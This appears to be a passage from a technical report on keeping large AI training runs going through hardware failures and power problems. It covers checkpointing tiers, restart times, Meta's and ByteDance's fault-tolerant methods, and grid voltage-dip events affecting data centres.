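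*From Detection to Recovery* reports that a training job on Lablup's 504-GPU cluster saved every 2.2 hours in its main phase, about three times the best interval. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours each, close to the 1.1 hours that the formula predicts. Repeated work took up between 2% and 3% of the project's time. Failures are rare enough on a cluster this small that saving too seldom wastes little time.

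A longer pause wastes more training time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) studied Meta's research clusters and assumed that each save and each restart took 5 minutes. Even with the best interval between saves, jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs made useful progress only about 90% of the time, though part of the lost time was spent waiting for machines on busy clusters.

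For the largest runs, Zhao and colleagues give 30 minutes as the typical interval between saves and cite Meta's work on Llama 3 as one example. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's own results. If each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected failures had lost 15 minutes of work, half that interval, repeated work alone would have taken up 8% of the 54 days. Meta reported a total loss of less than 10%, which would leave only about three minutes for each restart. Meta probably saved more often than every half hour, or had some faster way to recover.

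Meta's newer system saves to remote storage only about every 33 minutes, or every 100 steps of 20 seconds. If these saves were the only way to recover, they would be far too infrequent for 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 to 50 minutes, the chance of getting from one save to the next without a failure would be between 16% and 51%. Meta can wait that long because a failed replica normally copies the latest step's weights and optimizer state from a healthy replica's memory.

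### Copies in the memory of other machines

According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, saving periodically to storage would have made high goodput impossible at that scale. Google instead kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory, and after a hardware failure the run recovered directly from an intact copy. Goodput on Google's largest training job rose to 97%, from 85% with earlier models, though other improvements may have contributed.

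Saving copies in memory is fast because it avoids the storage system. Training leaves much of the network idle. Zhao and colleagues found that one server used an average of 1–3% of its network capacity. ByteDance sends copies to other machines in the gaps between training traffic. In the 16,384-GPU test, this cut the pause per save from 13 seconds to 0.02 seconds, and the job kept 99% of its normal speed while saving at every step.

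A developer must choose carefully where to put the copies. ByteDance's software sometimes removes a whole group of machines when it can't tell which one is faulty, so it stores each GPU's backup outside the groups that GPU works with. Han and colleagues' system instead puts the second copy on a neighbouring server in the same rack, because single servers fail far more often than racks and copying within a rack is faster. It relies on remote storage in the rare case that the whole rack fails.

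How many copies does a run need? Epoch AI answers this by calculating how often every machine holding a particular piece of the model would fail during the same training step. If the run lasts for a time D, each step lasts s, the cluster has N GPUs, each piece has k copies and each server fails at a rate of r, the expected number of such losses is

F = (D/s) × (N/k) × (rs)^k

Here D/s is the number of steps, N/k is the number of groups that hold the same piece, and (rs)^k is the chance that all k members of a group fail in one step. Epoch AI's example is a 60-day run with 10-second steps and servers that each fail once in 8,000 hours. The example gives one loss per 533 runs with two copies of each piece and one per 2.3 billion with three. These results match a cluster of about 60,000 GPUs, although the example specifies 1,000. For 1,000 GPUs, the formula gives one loss per about 32,000 runs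 with two copies.

The calculation also assumes that the run replaces a lost copy within one step. If replacement took 10 minutes, keeping two copies on 60,000 GPUs would fail in about one run in nine, but keeping three would fail in only one run in 640,000. Three copies therefore look sufficient even under much more pessimistic assumptions, as long as machines fail independently.

Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a blackout erases every copy held in memory at the site at once. Several power events shut down Reflection's entire fleet, and each would have had this effect. Epoch AI concludes that runs still need remote storage to protect them from power outages, fires and natural disasters.

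If a data centre loses power, a copy of the model in another one might survive. Google trained the largest Gemini model across several data centres, with different copies of the model on different groups of chips, so a complete copy could have kept running through a blackout at one site. This protection depends on how the developer divides up the model. Some systems save memory by splitting the optimizer's state across the copies, so no single copy can restore the run.

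Zhao and colleagues also describe systems that save only when a failure occurs. These can't help in a blackout, because the machines that would write the checkpoint have already lost power. A site whose batteries briefly powered the servers, network and storage all at once might still save a checkpoint. At 2 TB per second, writing Beam's pre-training checkpoint would take about four seconds.

### Tiers of storage

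Because each type of storage survives different failures, large systems use several at once. Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* describes a service that first looks for a checkpoint on the server itself, then on other servers in the cluster, and uses Google's central storage only if no copy remains in the cluster. Google Cloud says saving even the biggest models takes under 5 minutes.

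The table shows how often published systems save to each tier and how much work a run loses if that tier holds the newest surviving copy.

| Location of the copy | Published interval | What the copy survives | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's own memory | Every step (ByteDance) | A software crash | About one step |
| Another server's memory | Every step (ByteDance) | The loss of one server | About one step |
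| A disk in the server | In the background, after the copy to memory (ByteDance) | A power cut | A few steps, if the disks kept up |
| The cluster's shared storage | 5 minutes (DeepSeek) | A power cut or the loss of many servers | 2.5 minutes on average |
| Remote storage | 33 minutes (Meta) | The loss of the cluster, if the storage is far enough away | 17 minutes on average |

Disks keep their contents without power, so a blackout does not destroy the checkpoints on them. But until power returns, the developer can't read these checkpoints or use them to continue the run at another site.

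Saves to the slowest tier can be much further apart than in the table. MaxText, Google's open-source training software, saves to persistent storage every 10,000 steps by default, according to its *Emergency checkpointing* documentation. With 20-second steps, that would be once every 2.3 days. The documentation recommends much more frequent local saves, but these go to memory and would not survive a blackout.

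### What a blackout costs

A run on 100,000 GPUs might save a durable checkpoint every hour and keep all its other copies in memory. If a blackout hit the whole site without warning, the run would lose all its work since the last durable checkpoint. That could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly an hour of work, with an average of half an hour, or 50,000 GPU-hours.

The true average is slightly higher, because a checkpoint is no use until the run has finished writing it. If writing takes 5 minutes, a blackout during that time forces the run back to the previous checkpoint, and the average loss rises to 35 minutes.

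Either loss is small compared with the outage. A six-hour blackout would delay the run by about six and a half hours, plus the time to restart. Only half an hour of that delay is repeated work, so saving more often would barely shorten it. With one such blackout a month, the run would spend less than 0.1% of its time repeating work.

Storing each hourly checkpoint at another site would not require an unusual network connection. Sending Beam's 7.7 TB every hour takes about 17 gigabits per second. A model with 2 trillion weights, the size Meta mentions in its account of silent data corruption, would need 62 gigabits per second, assuming 14 bytes per weight and so a checkpoint of about 28 TB. That is about 2% of the network capacity of a single server in ByteDance's clusters, which has eight links of 400 gigabits per second, though the checkpoints would travel much farther. Salpekar and colleagues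 do not specify whether Meta's remote storage is at another site.

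## How a run restarts, or keeps going, after a failure

When a run keeps recent copies of the model in memory, a hardware failure loses only about one step of work. The restart then wastes more computing time than the lost work, because the whole cluster waits for it to finish. Some developers have tried to shorten that wait, and others let the healthy machines keep training without the broken one.

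### The stages of a restart

The table divides a restart into stages. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* gives typical times for noticing and locating a fault, and Salpekar and colleagues timed the later stages on Meta's clusters.

| Stage | What happens | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software notices that training has stopped | About 1 minute if there is an error message |
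| Diagnosis | Software or staff find the faulty machine | 2 to 15 minutes if there is an error message |
| Replacement | A spare machine takes over | Up to 5 minutes if Meta has no spare in reserve |
| Connection | All GPUs reconnect to each other | 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, about 200 for 98,000 |
| Loading | The training software starts and loads the checkpoint | Similar at every cluster size |
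| First step | The job trains its first batch of data | Up to several minutes, compared with 20 seconds normally |

A hang doesn't leave an error message, as a crash usually does. The healthy GPUs keep waiting for the missing data until a timer expires, and too short a timer would stop jobs that are merely slow. Zhao and colleagues say the default limit in Nvidia's communication library is ten minutes, while ByteDance's engineers describe waits of 30 or 60 minutes.

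Diagnosis can take even longer. ByteDance's engineers spent more than an hour and a half tracing one hang by hand, and needed over eight hours of stress tests to find GPUs that were silently corrupting data. Meta has automated much of this search. Every 5 to 20 seconds, its software collects a record of the data exchanges that each GPU has joined. When a job hangs, the software works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one blocking the rest. This takes less than five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. To test it, engineers caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs of hundreds of GPUs, and the software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

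When a cluster grows sixfold, from 16,000 to 98,000 GPUs, connection time grows nearly twelvefold. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), another Meta paper, attributes this growth partly to network congestion and to operations that have to run one after another. It reports that Nvidia's standard library needs over 4 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and that Meta's own version is up to 11 times faster. An 11-fold improvement at that scale would cut the time to less than half a minute, but Salpekar and colleagues measured 200 seconds with a customised library. The two papers may have tested different versions or timed different parts of the process.

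The first step is slow because the software has to compile code for the GPUs, set up its checkpointing and fetch several batches of data in advance.

In total, a restart at 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. The figure is rough because some stages vary widely and Meta's engineers lacked the resources to repeat the largest tests. Other operators have taken much longer. Reflection's pre-training job typically took 50 minutes to restart. Zhao and colleagues cite a case in which connecting 2,048 GPUs took about 1,000 seconds, nearly 60 times as long as Meta needed for 16,000.

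### Meta's case for 100,000 GPUs

If a failure occurs every T minutes and each one stops the run for R minutes, the effective training time is

E = (T − R) / T

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes on average and takes 10 minutes to recover. The run therefore trains for only 8 minutes out of every 18, or 44% of the time, which they call unacceptable.

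This calculation leaves out repeated work. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on replacing machines without restarting the whole job, estimates from Meta's figures that a run relying only on remote checkpoints would repeat an average of 16.7 minutes of work after each failure. The repeated work and the restart would together take nearly 27 minutes. Since failures come every 18 minutes, the run would barely advance. Reaching even 44% requires more recent copies of the model, such as those in other machines' memory.

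Meta's figure for the failure rate is harder to defend than its figure for the restart time. If failures per GPU were as frequent as in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure only every 50 minutes. With a 10-minute restart, effective training time would be (50 − 10)/50, or 80%.

An older Meta study may explain the gap. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day on one cluster of A100 GPUs and 2.34 on another. At those rates, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes or every 49 minutes, respectively. Meta's engineers may have taken the 18-minute figure from the less reliable cluster, where staff also replaced GPUs about three times as often, perhaps because its jobs strained them more. If the figure does come from that cluster, 80% is the better estimate for a synchronous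 run on Meta's newer machines.

Failure rates also change from month to month. Over a year, the rate on the less reliable cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug and a few servers with bad network links caused some of the peaks. At the highest rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 6.6 minutes, and a job that took ten minutes to restart would make almost no progress until engineers fixed the cause.

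### Training through a failure

Meta's fault-tolerant method lets a replica leave the job and return while the others continue. Using more than Meta's 10 to 20 replicas would reduce the computing power lost with each failure but require more memory.

Suppose a GPU fails in one of twelve replicas. The other replicas detect this when the gradient exchange has been stuck for 60 seconds. By then, some GPUs may have received the combined gradients and others may not have, so the software checks every GPU in each surviving replica. If they have all finished the exchange, the replica updates its weights and moves on. Otherwise, the whole replica discards its gradients and retries the step, which is safe because none of its weights have changed.

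The surviving replicas then form a new group without the missing one. Nvidia's library makes this difficult because it controls communication from the GPUs, which are poorly suited to complicated logic. An earlier Meta prototype had to reboot every machine to change the group. In the new method, CPUs track the group's members, open and close connections, and handle errors, while the GPUs still combine the gradients. Transfers are about as fast as with Nvidia's library.

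Meanwhile, the broken replica gets a replacement machine, restarts its software and rebuilds its internal connections. It then has to catch up with a model that the other replicas are still changing. Say they are about to train step 100. While they compute their gradients, the returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99. It has no gradient of its own for step 100, so it sends zero. The total is

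G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0

All twelve replicas now have the same weights and optimizer state from step 99 and the same total G, so they all compute the same weights for step 100. From step 101, the returning replica trains normally. Copying usually takes less time than a training step. If it takes longer, the other replicas may wait, up to a time limit.

Meta tested the method once at full scale, using 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Each of the 12 replicas held a model with several trillion weights. When engineers shut down one replica, the others stopped for about three minutes and then resumed at normal speed. When the missing replica returned, the job stalled for another 100 seconds, partly because the first step was slow.

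Salpekar and colleagues report a total stall of about three minutes, but these two stalls add up to more than four and a half. The lower figure seems to exclude the 45 seconds added by each of two problems, a bug that made the software rebuild connections unnecessarily and a system that prevents abrupt changes in the cluster's power consumption. Meta had fixed the bug and found a solution to the second problem, but was still waiting for 100,000 GPUs to become available so it could repeat the test.

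To calculate effective training time, Salpekar and colleagues assume that a full repair takes ten minutes. The job is stopped for three of those minutes and runs on 11 of its 12 replicas for the other seven. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, this gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, but the 80% it reports requires 11/12. The next table applies the same calculation to both failure rates and to the stall Meta measured.

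| Time between failures | Full restart | Fault-tolerant, as measured | Fault-tolerant, after both fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 72% | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 90% | 93% |

The benefit is much smaller at the lower failure rate, but gaining 13 percentage points on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs is still like adding 13,000 GPUs that never stop.

When replicas drop out and rejoin, the amount of data in each training step changes, which could make the finished model worse. Repeating a full-scale run would be too expensive, so Meta tested this by training small mixture-of-experts models on 256 GPUs. The models used 3 billion weights at a time and trained on 500 billion tokens, or pieces of text. In the harshest test, engineers removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The training error and the scores on four test sets fluctuated, but over the whole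 run they were indistinguishable from those of a run without failures. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced the fluctuations.

Meta's engineers acknowledge that results from 256 GPUs might not carry over to a full-scale run, but note that developers routinely use smaller runs to choose training settings.

### Shortening the restart

ByteDance keeps its training synchronous and concentrates on restarting faster. It keeps warm spares that have already passed their health checks, so they can join a job without all its machines being rescheduled. It also saves time by removing a whole group of suspect machines, because searching longer for the fault would leave thousands of GPUs idle. Engineers hold back some code changes until the next failure, so that one restart handles both. This can avoid many restarts, since manual restarts to change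 code or data made up 17% of all incidents over three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*.

Even a huge cluster needs relatively few spare servers. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of one million GPUs would lose 20 servers an hour. If each takes a day to replace, 480 servers are out of service on average, or about 0.4% of the cluster. Having enough spares for all but the worst 1% of cases, as ByteDance does, would take about 530 servers. The spares can do low-priority work until they are needed.

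*Leto* describes a system that needs no spare if the hardware still works. A separate program holds the model's state in memory, so the state survives when the training process crashes. A second training process waits on the same GPUs with its connections already open, ready to finish the interrupted step. If the hardware is broken, the system has to use ordinary checkpoints.

FFTrainer, a system by Zhao and colleagues, speeds up several stages of recovery. Each machine sends regular signals to show that it is working, so the system can detect a failure without waiting for a long timer to expire. FFTrainer also opens only the connections that training needs, and loads the model while they are forming. When the number of GPUs changes, *LiveR* (2026) prepares the new arrangement in the background while training continues on the old one. Some faults need no restart. For example, the library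 described in *MCCL* can switch in about 12 milliseconds to a new communication schedule that avoids a slow link.

| Method | GPUs in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's fault-tolerant training | 98,000 | Stall of 3 to 5 minutes instead of 10 |
| ByteDance's warm spares | 16,384 | Recovery up to 10.9 times faster |
| FFTrainer | 128 | Recovery in 29 seconds instead of about 1,000 |
| Leto | Up to 72 | Recovery 3.6 to 6.5 times faster |
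| LiveR | 32 | Average pause of 9 seconds instead of about 170 |

The last three methods might help less on a large cluster, where connecting the GPUs takes up more of the restart time. Leto's developers also simulated a job on 131,072 GPUs with a recoverable crash every ten minutes, and it spent over 95% of its time on productive work. But at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved fewer than a quarter of failures, so a real job would need another method for the rest.

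### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, many of the machines only generate text. These can work independently, so if one breaks, the others can continue and take over its work. The machines that update the weights still work in lockstep, so one failure stops them all. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training*, cite estimates that generation takes up about 80% of the time in reasoning tasks and 50% in tasks that use tools.

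Reflection's reinforcement-learning run used 10,500 GPUs over four weeks. When a trainer failed, the whole job had to restart, but trainer failures were only about 16% of the total, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The generators, which produced the samples for training, recovered from failures without stopping the rest of the job.

This advantage depends on the software. *Laminar* (2025) reports that in earlier systems, one broken generator could force the whole job to restart from a checkpoint. Many of these systems sent new weights to the generators through Nvidia's communication library, which could not easily drop or add a machine. A failure also erased the broken machine's unfinished attempts, and a single attempt at a complex task can take hours. Laminar separates the parts of the system so that each can recover without the others.

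Faults are also harder to detect in reinforcement learning, because a generator that is waiting for a tool to return a result can look the same as one that has hung. Chen and colleagues therefore built a system that treats trainers and generators differently. It acts if the trainers do no computation for five minutes. If a generator produces nothing for one minute, it first checks whether the machine still responds.

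When a trainer fails, the system can replace it with one of the generators while the other generators keep working. It also saves a checkpoint at every step, which adds little delay because a step of reinforcement learning can last minutes or hours and saving pauses the trainers for less than five seconds. In a test on 256 GPUs, with deliberate trainer faults in about 10% of steps, effective training time was over 80%, compared with 60% when ByteDance's system restarted the whole job.

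Interruptions can also change what the model learns. If they occur at a constant rate λ, an answer that takes time L to generate finishes without one with probability e^(−λL), so short answers are more likely to finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that restarting interrupted answers from scratch would train the model to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's system instead records every token as the model generates it. After a hardware fault, the system feeds the recorded text back into the model and continues the answer from where it stopped.

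### Whether failures limit the size of a cluster

Epoch AI calculated how large a cluster could grow before failures came as quickly as the run could save its progress. It assumed one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and 2.5 seconds to write Llama 3's checkpoint to storage:

50,000 hours / 2.5 seconds ≈ 72 million GPUs

Epoch AI rounds this limit to 70 million GPUs. Copying each GPU's share of the checkpoint into the memory of four others would take 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million. Epoch AI found no practical limit for larger models, which would suit larger clusters better.

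None of these results includes the time needed to restart. Epoch AI mentions a recovery time of about five minutes, but its main formula counts only saving and repeated work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* gives a formula that includes restarts. For a long job that does not have to queue for machines, effective training time is approximately

E ≈ (1 − f × (R + t/2)) / (1 + c/t)

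where f is the number of failures per minute, R is the restart time, t is the interval between checkpoints and c is the pause for each save. Suppose that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 50 minutes, takes ten minutes to restart and pauses for 2.43 seconds every two minutes to save. Its effective training time is 76%. Saving and repeated work each cost about 2% of the time, but restarts cost 20%.

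Restarting therefore imposes a much lower limit than saving does. A run can make almost no progress if it fails as quickly as it can recover. The table shows when this would happen at Epoch AI's failure rate.

| Method | Stall per failure | GPUs at which stalls would fill all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 10 minutes | 300,000 |
| Meta's fault-tolerant training, as measured | 4.7 minutes | 640,000 |
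| Meta's fault-tolerant training, after both fixes | 3 minutes | 1 million |

A run at half these sizes would lose half its time. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters, which would lower the limits further, but Meta's more recent failure rate would raise them by about two thirds. Colossus 2 probably already has nearly 600,000 GPUs, so a single synchronous job across the whole site would make little or no progress if every failure meant a ten-minute restart.

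Google DeepMind has developed a method that lets the rest of a training run continue when part of it fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the cluster into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data. Learners send their weights, one fragment at a time, to a central program that runs on ordinary processors, rather than exchanging gradients with one another. The program merges the fragments from whichever learners are available and sends back the result, so if one learner fails, the others carry on. Unlike in synchronous training, the copies are not identical at every step.

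The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average, nearly six times Llama 3's failure rate, so the cluster had a failure about every 13 seconds. At Llama 3's rate, a cluster would need about 14 million GPUs to fail this often. When each failure stopped everything until the broken part returned, the simulated cluster did useful work only 18% of the time. A synchronous run that could continue without the broken part reached 40%, and a run with 16 learners reached 86%.

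The method matched ordinary training in tests on small models, with up to 9 billion weights. A model with 5 billion weights, trained with the simulated failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, averaged 69.8 in text tests, compared with 70.1 for a model trained synchronously without failures. But the researchers had only on the order of a thousand real chips, and their simulation assumed that chips fail independently. How fast a learner recovers also matters. The simulation allowed tens of seconds for each reconfiguration, while Meta assumes ten minutes to restore a replica.

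Individual hardware failures therefore do not set a fixed limit on cluster size. Epoch AI's conclusion is probably right, but its projections of 70 million and 560 million GPUs make the problem seem much further off than it is. Synchronous training with full restarts becomes very wasteful between 100,000 and 300,000 GPUs, depending on the failure rate. Beyond that, developers need much faster restarts or a way to keep training through failures. Even then, most of the cluster has to keep working, and a site-wide power failure leaves no healthy replica at that site to continue the run.

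## How grid faults and power swings reach the chips

A short circuit on the grid can lower the voltage across a district for less than a tenth of a second. Lights may flicker, but many data centres switch to backup power, sometimes for hours. Synchronous training runs also cause disturbances, because their power demand rises and falls within seconds, straining both the grid and the data centre's own equipment.

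### From the transmission line to the rack

When a broken part short-circuits a high-voltage line, a very large current flows into the fault and the voltage drops in the surrounding area. Relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers at both ends of the line, which isolates the fault and lets the voltage recover. This typically takes a few cycles of the alternating current, or around 50 milliseconds.

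Many faults, such as those from lightning, are temporary, so the breakers soon reconnect the line to test whether the fault has gone. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen. This cycle repeats a few times before the breakers leave the line disconnected, so one broken part can cause several dips within a minute or two.

At the data centre, the UPS takes over within a fraction of a cycle. What happens next depends on the equipment, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada.

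In most designs the UPS uses batteries, either in central units of 2 to 5 megawatts or in small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. When the voltage recovers, the UPS quickly returns the computers to grid power. The generators have to take over only if the outage outlasts the batteries.

Other sites use a flywheel connected to a diesel engine. The spinning flywheel generates power until the engine starts and takes over. The engine starts even if the grid recovers within milliseconds, and staff usually have to return the site to grid power by hand.

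Some battery systems also count voltage dips. After a set number within a set period, typically three in a minute, they move the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid, presumably because repeated dips could be the start of a longer outage. But a line that recloses several times can produce the same pattern when the rest of the grid is healthy.

In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls this a coordination failure. Data centre engineers chose cautious settings because switching to battery power costs them almost nothing, while losing a rack is expensive. Each setting made sense for a single building, but the industry copied designs from site to site, so thousands of devices now react to the same dip in the same way.

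### Three events in Virginia

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line there. The breakers tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid during a series of six voltage dips that together lasted only a third of a second. NERC found that all of the lost demand came from data centres, whose own equipment had disconnected it. About 1,260 MW moved to backup power at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed there for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the systems that count dips.

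When demand disappears this suddenly, power plants briefly generate more than customers use, and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. In this case, the frequency reached 60.047 hertz (Hz), compared with the usual 60, and the voltage reached 107% of normal. Neither level was dangerous, but operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

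A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States.

The largest event so far began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion, the local utility. The fitting had apparently overheated because of badly tightened bolts. The protection system correctly cleared the fault within two to three cycles each time, but the breakers kept trying to reconnect the line for 81 seconds.

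The first 2,970 MW of load disconnected 24 seconds after the line first opened, after three attempts to reconnect the line had failed. That would fit a system that counts voltage dips, though PJM says only that the cause was probably how the data centres handle changes in voltage. Another 1,099 MW disconnected 67 seconds later. PJM attributes this second loss to the high voltage that followed the first, but new dips may have contributed, because two more attempts to reconnect the line had failed in the 15 seconds before it.

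The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by only about 3,800 MW, possibly because some of the first wave returned before the second left. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its permitted limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour, much sooner than most of those affected in 2024.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argued that data centres should not disconnect over a fault that the grid clears normally. Grid operators' main concern is the size of these events. PJM lost two and a half times as much demand in 2026 as in either earlier event, although each began with a failure on only one line.

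### Whether the computers stopped

According to Savalia, when a building switches successfully to backup power, its computers keep running without interruption, and the operator may not record a problem at all. A training run there would lose no work or time, as long as the generators could carry the whole load until the building returned to the grid.

The accounts from NERC, PJM and Dominion don't identify any training run that stopped. This is weak evidence that none did, because they rely on demand measured from the grid's side, which would not reveal a job that crashed during the transfer. None of the five largest AI sites is in northern Virginia, so the events mostly show how other data centres respond.

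The clearest evidence that power problems stop training comes from Reflection's power events. The company does not attribute them to the grid, and a fault in a building's own power system could have had the same effect.

A voltage dip can disrupt cooling even when the computers keep running. Pumps, fans and chillers are also sensitive to voltage, and a UPS that protects the computers may not protect the cooling equipment.

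### Training halls without backup power

Microsoft left out most of this protection at Fairwater Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The company chose the site partly for its reliable grid supply. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the GPUs there therefore have no on-site generation, UPS systems or second power feed. This cost less and let Microsoft open the site sooner. The description covers only the GPUs, so storage and network equipment may still have backup.

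Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the time without power would be

0.01% × 8,760 hours = 0.88 hours, or about 53 minutes a year

0.1% × 8,760 hours = 8.8 hours a year

Microsoft published this figure about a month after the site opened, so it describes what the company expected, not a long operating record.

Availability also doesn't measure how often the power fails, which matters a great deal to a training run. The table compares three years with different outages, on the assumption that every outage crashes the run, which then takes ten minutes to restart and repeats half an hour of work on average.

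| Outages in a year | Availability | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| One of 53 minutes | 99.99% | 1.6 hours (0.02%) |
| 53 of one minute each | 99.99% | 36 hours (0.4%) |
| 53 dips of 60 milliseconds each | 99.99999% | 35 hours (0.4%) |

The dips total about three seconds but cause nearly as much loss as the one-minute outages. Without a UPS, a dip is also more likely to crash a run. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) notes that the electronics supplying a data centre's computers store little energy of their own, and that deep dips can make them trip.

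Restarting a whole site after a power failure could take much longer than ten minutes, because every machine has to boot and the cooling has to recover. But even if each of the 53 restarts took two hours, the run would lose only about 1.5% of the year, compared with around 20% for a 100,000-GPU run that restarts completely after every hardware failure. Going without backup power therefore looks reasonable for training wherever the grid is as reliable as Microsoft expects.

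The trade-off is worse for inference, because an outage immediately cuts off users. Microsoft designed the site for several kinds of work and connected it to the company's other data centres, which could take over some inference requests.

### Swings in a run's own demand

For most of a training step, GPUs run at close to full power. When they pause to exchange gradients or save a checkpoint, their consumption can fall almost to idle. Because they work in lockstep, their power use rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, puts the resulting swings at tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs and reports that each cycle can last from less than a second to tens of seconds.

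The timing of the swings matters as well as their size. Parts of a power system have natural frequencies, and small swings repeated at one of those frequencies can build into large oscillations.

| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Regions of the grid that long transmission lines connect |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in nearby plants |
| About 7 to over 100 Hz | The shafts of turbines and generators |

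Choukse and colleagues measured a large job on H100 GPUs and found that its power swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps the first two ranges. They also warn that training could damage turbine shafts, but by their figures, the strongest swings in this job were too slow to do so. Other jobs will swing at different frequencies, and abrupt changes in power also contain weaker, faster components.

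Such oscillations can spread far, as grid operators saw in January 2019, when a faulty power plant in Florida drove one with swings of about 200 MW. It stopped only when the plant went out of service, but it caused no serious disruption. The engineers worry that a large training job could cause much larger swings.

So far, the reported damage is inside data centres. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, a Bloomberg report (Malik, 2026), describes batteries, generators and cooling systems that malfunction or wear out far sooner than their owners expected. Amber Villegas-Williamson of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres on reliability, compares the effect to over-revving a car engine. Shannon Miller, who runs a company that works on data-centre power systems, says half the demand of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds.

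It is unclear from these accounts how common the damage is, but it affects the equipment meant to keep a run going when the grid fails. A worn battery may seem to work normally until the first real outage, when a whole building depends on it. Engineers who calculate the risk of an outage can't safely assume that the backup system's condition is independent of the training job.

A crash causes an even larger change in power demand, since most of the run's load disappears at once and returns when the job restarts. Nvidia notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. Limiting these changes can also delay recovery, as it did in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs.

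### Ways to smooth the demand

The simplest remedy is to give the GPUs extra work whenever training leaves them idle. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU's activity and, when it drops, runs large matrix multiplications solely to keep power consumption up. The program has to stop these quickly when training resumes. To smooth swings at 20 Hz, it would have to act every 50 milliseconds. The GPU's most reliable power readings arrive only every 100 milliseconds, so Firefly uses faster activity counters instead.

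Firefly, a program for protecting the grid, slowed training by less than 5%. A slowdown near that limit would lose about as much training time as all the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Firefly also uses some of each server's CPU capacity, and it could make the run less reliable because it shares the GPU with the training job, so a fault in either one can crash the other.

Nvidia has built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets how fast each GPU's power may rise or fall, a minimum power level, and how long the GPU should hold that level after work stops. The GPU holds it by deliberately burning power. In a simulation based on the measured job, a minimum of 90% of full power increased energy use by 10.5%.

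The chips' own smoothing may still not satisfy a strict utility. Their minimum power draw can't exceed 90% of full power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, which leaves a range of at least 20%. If a utility allowed a 100-MW job to vary by only 10 MW, this smoothing would not be enough.

The companies also disagree about how long the feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, though they say only real use will show how long it lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives it one to two years, depending on use. Nvidia engineers helped write the first paper, and Oracle was presenting its own software as an alternative, so each company had an interest in its estimate.

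Energy storage avoids most of the waste. A battery or capacitor in the rack charges while the GPUs are communicating and discharges while they calculate, so the grid supplies steadier power. It can also reduce the site's peak demand. But storing enough energy to cover the start and end of a job would take a lot of expensive equipment that the site would rarely use.

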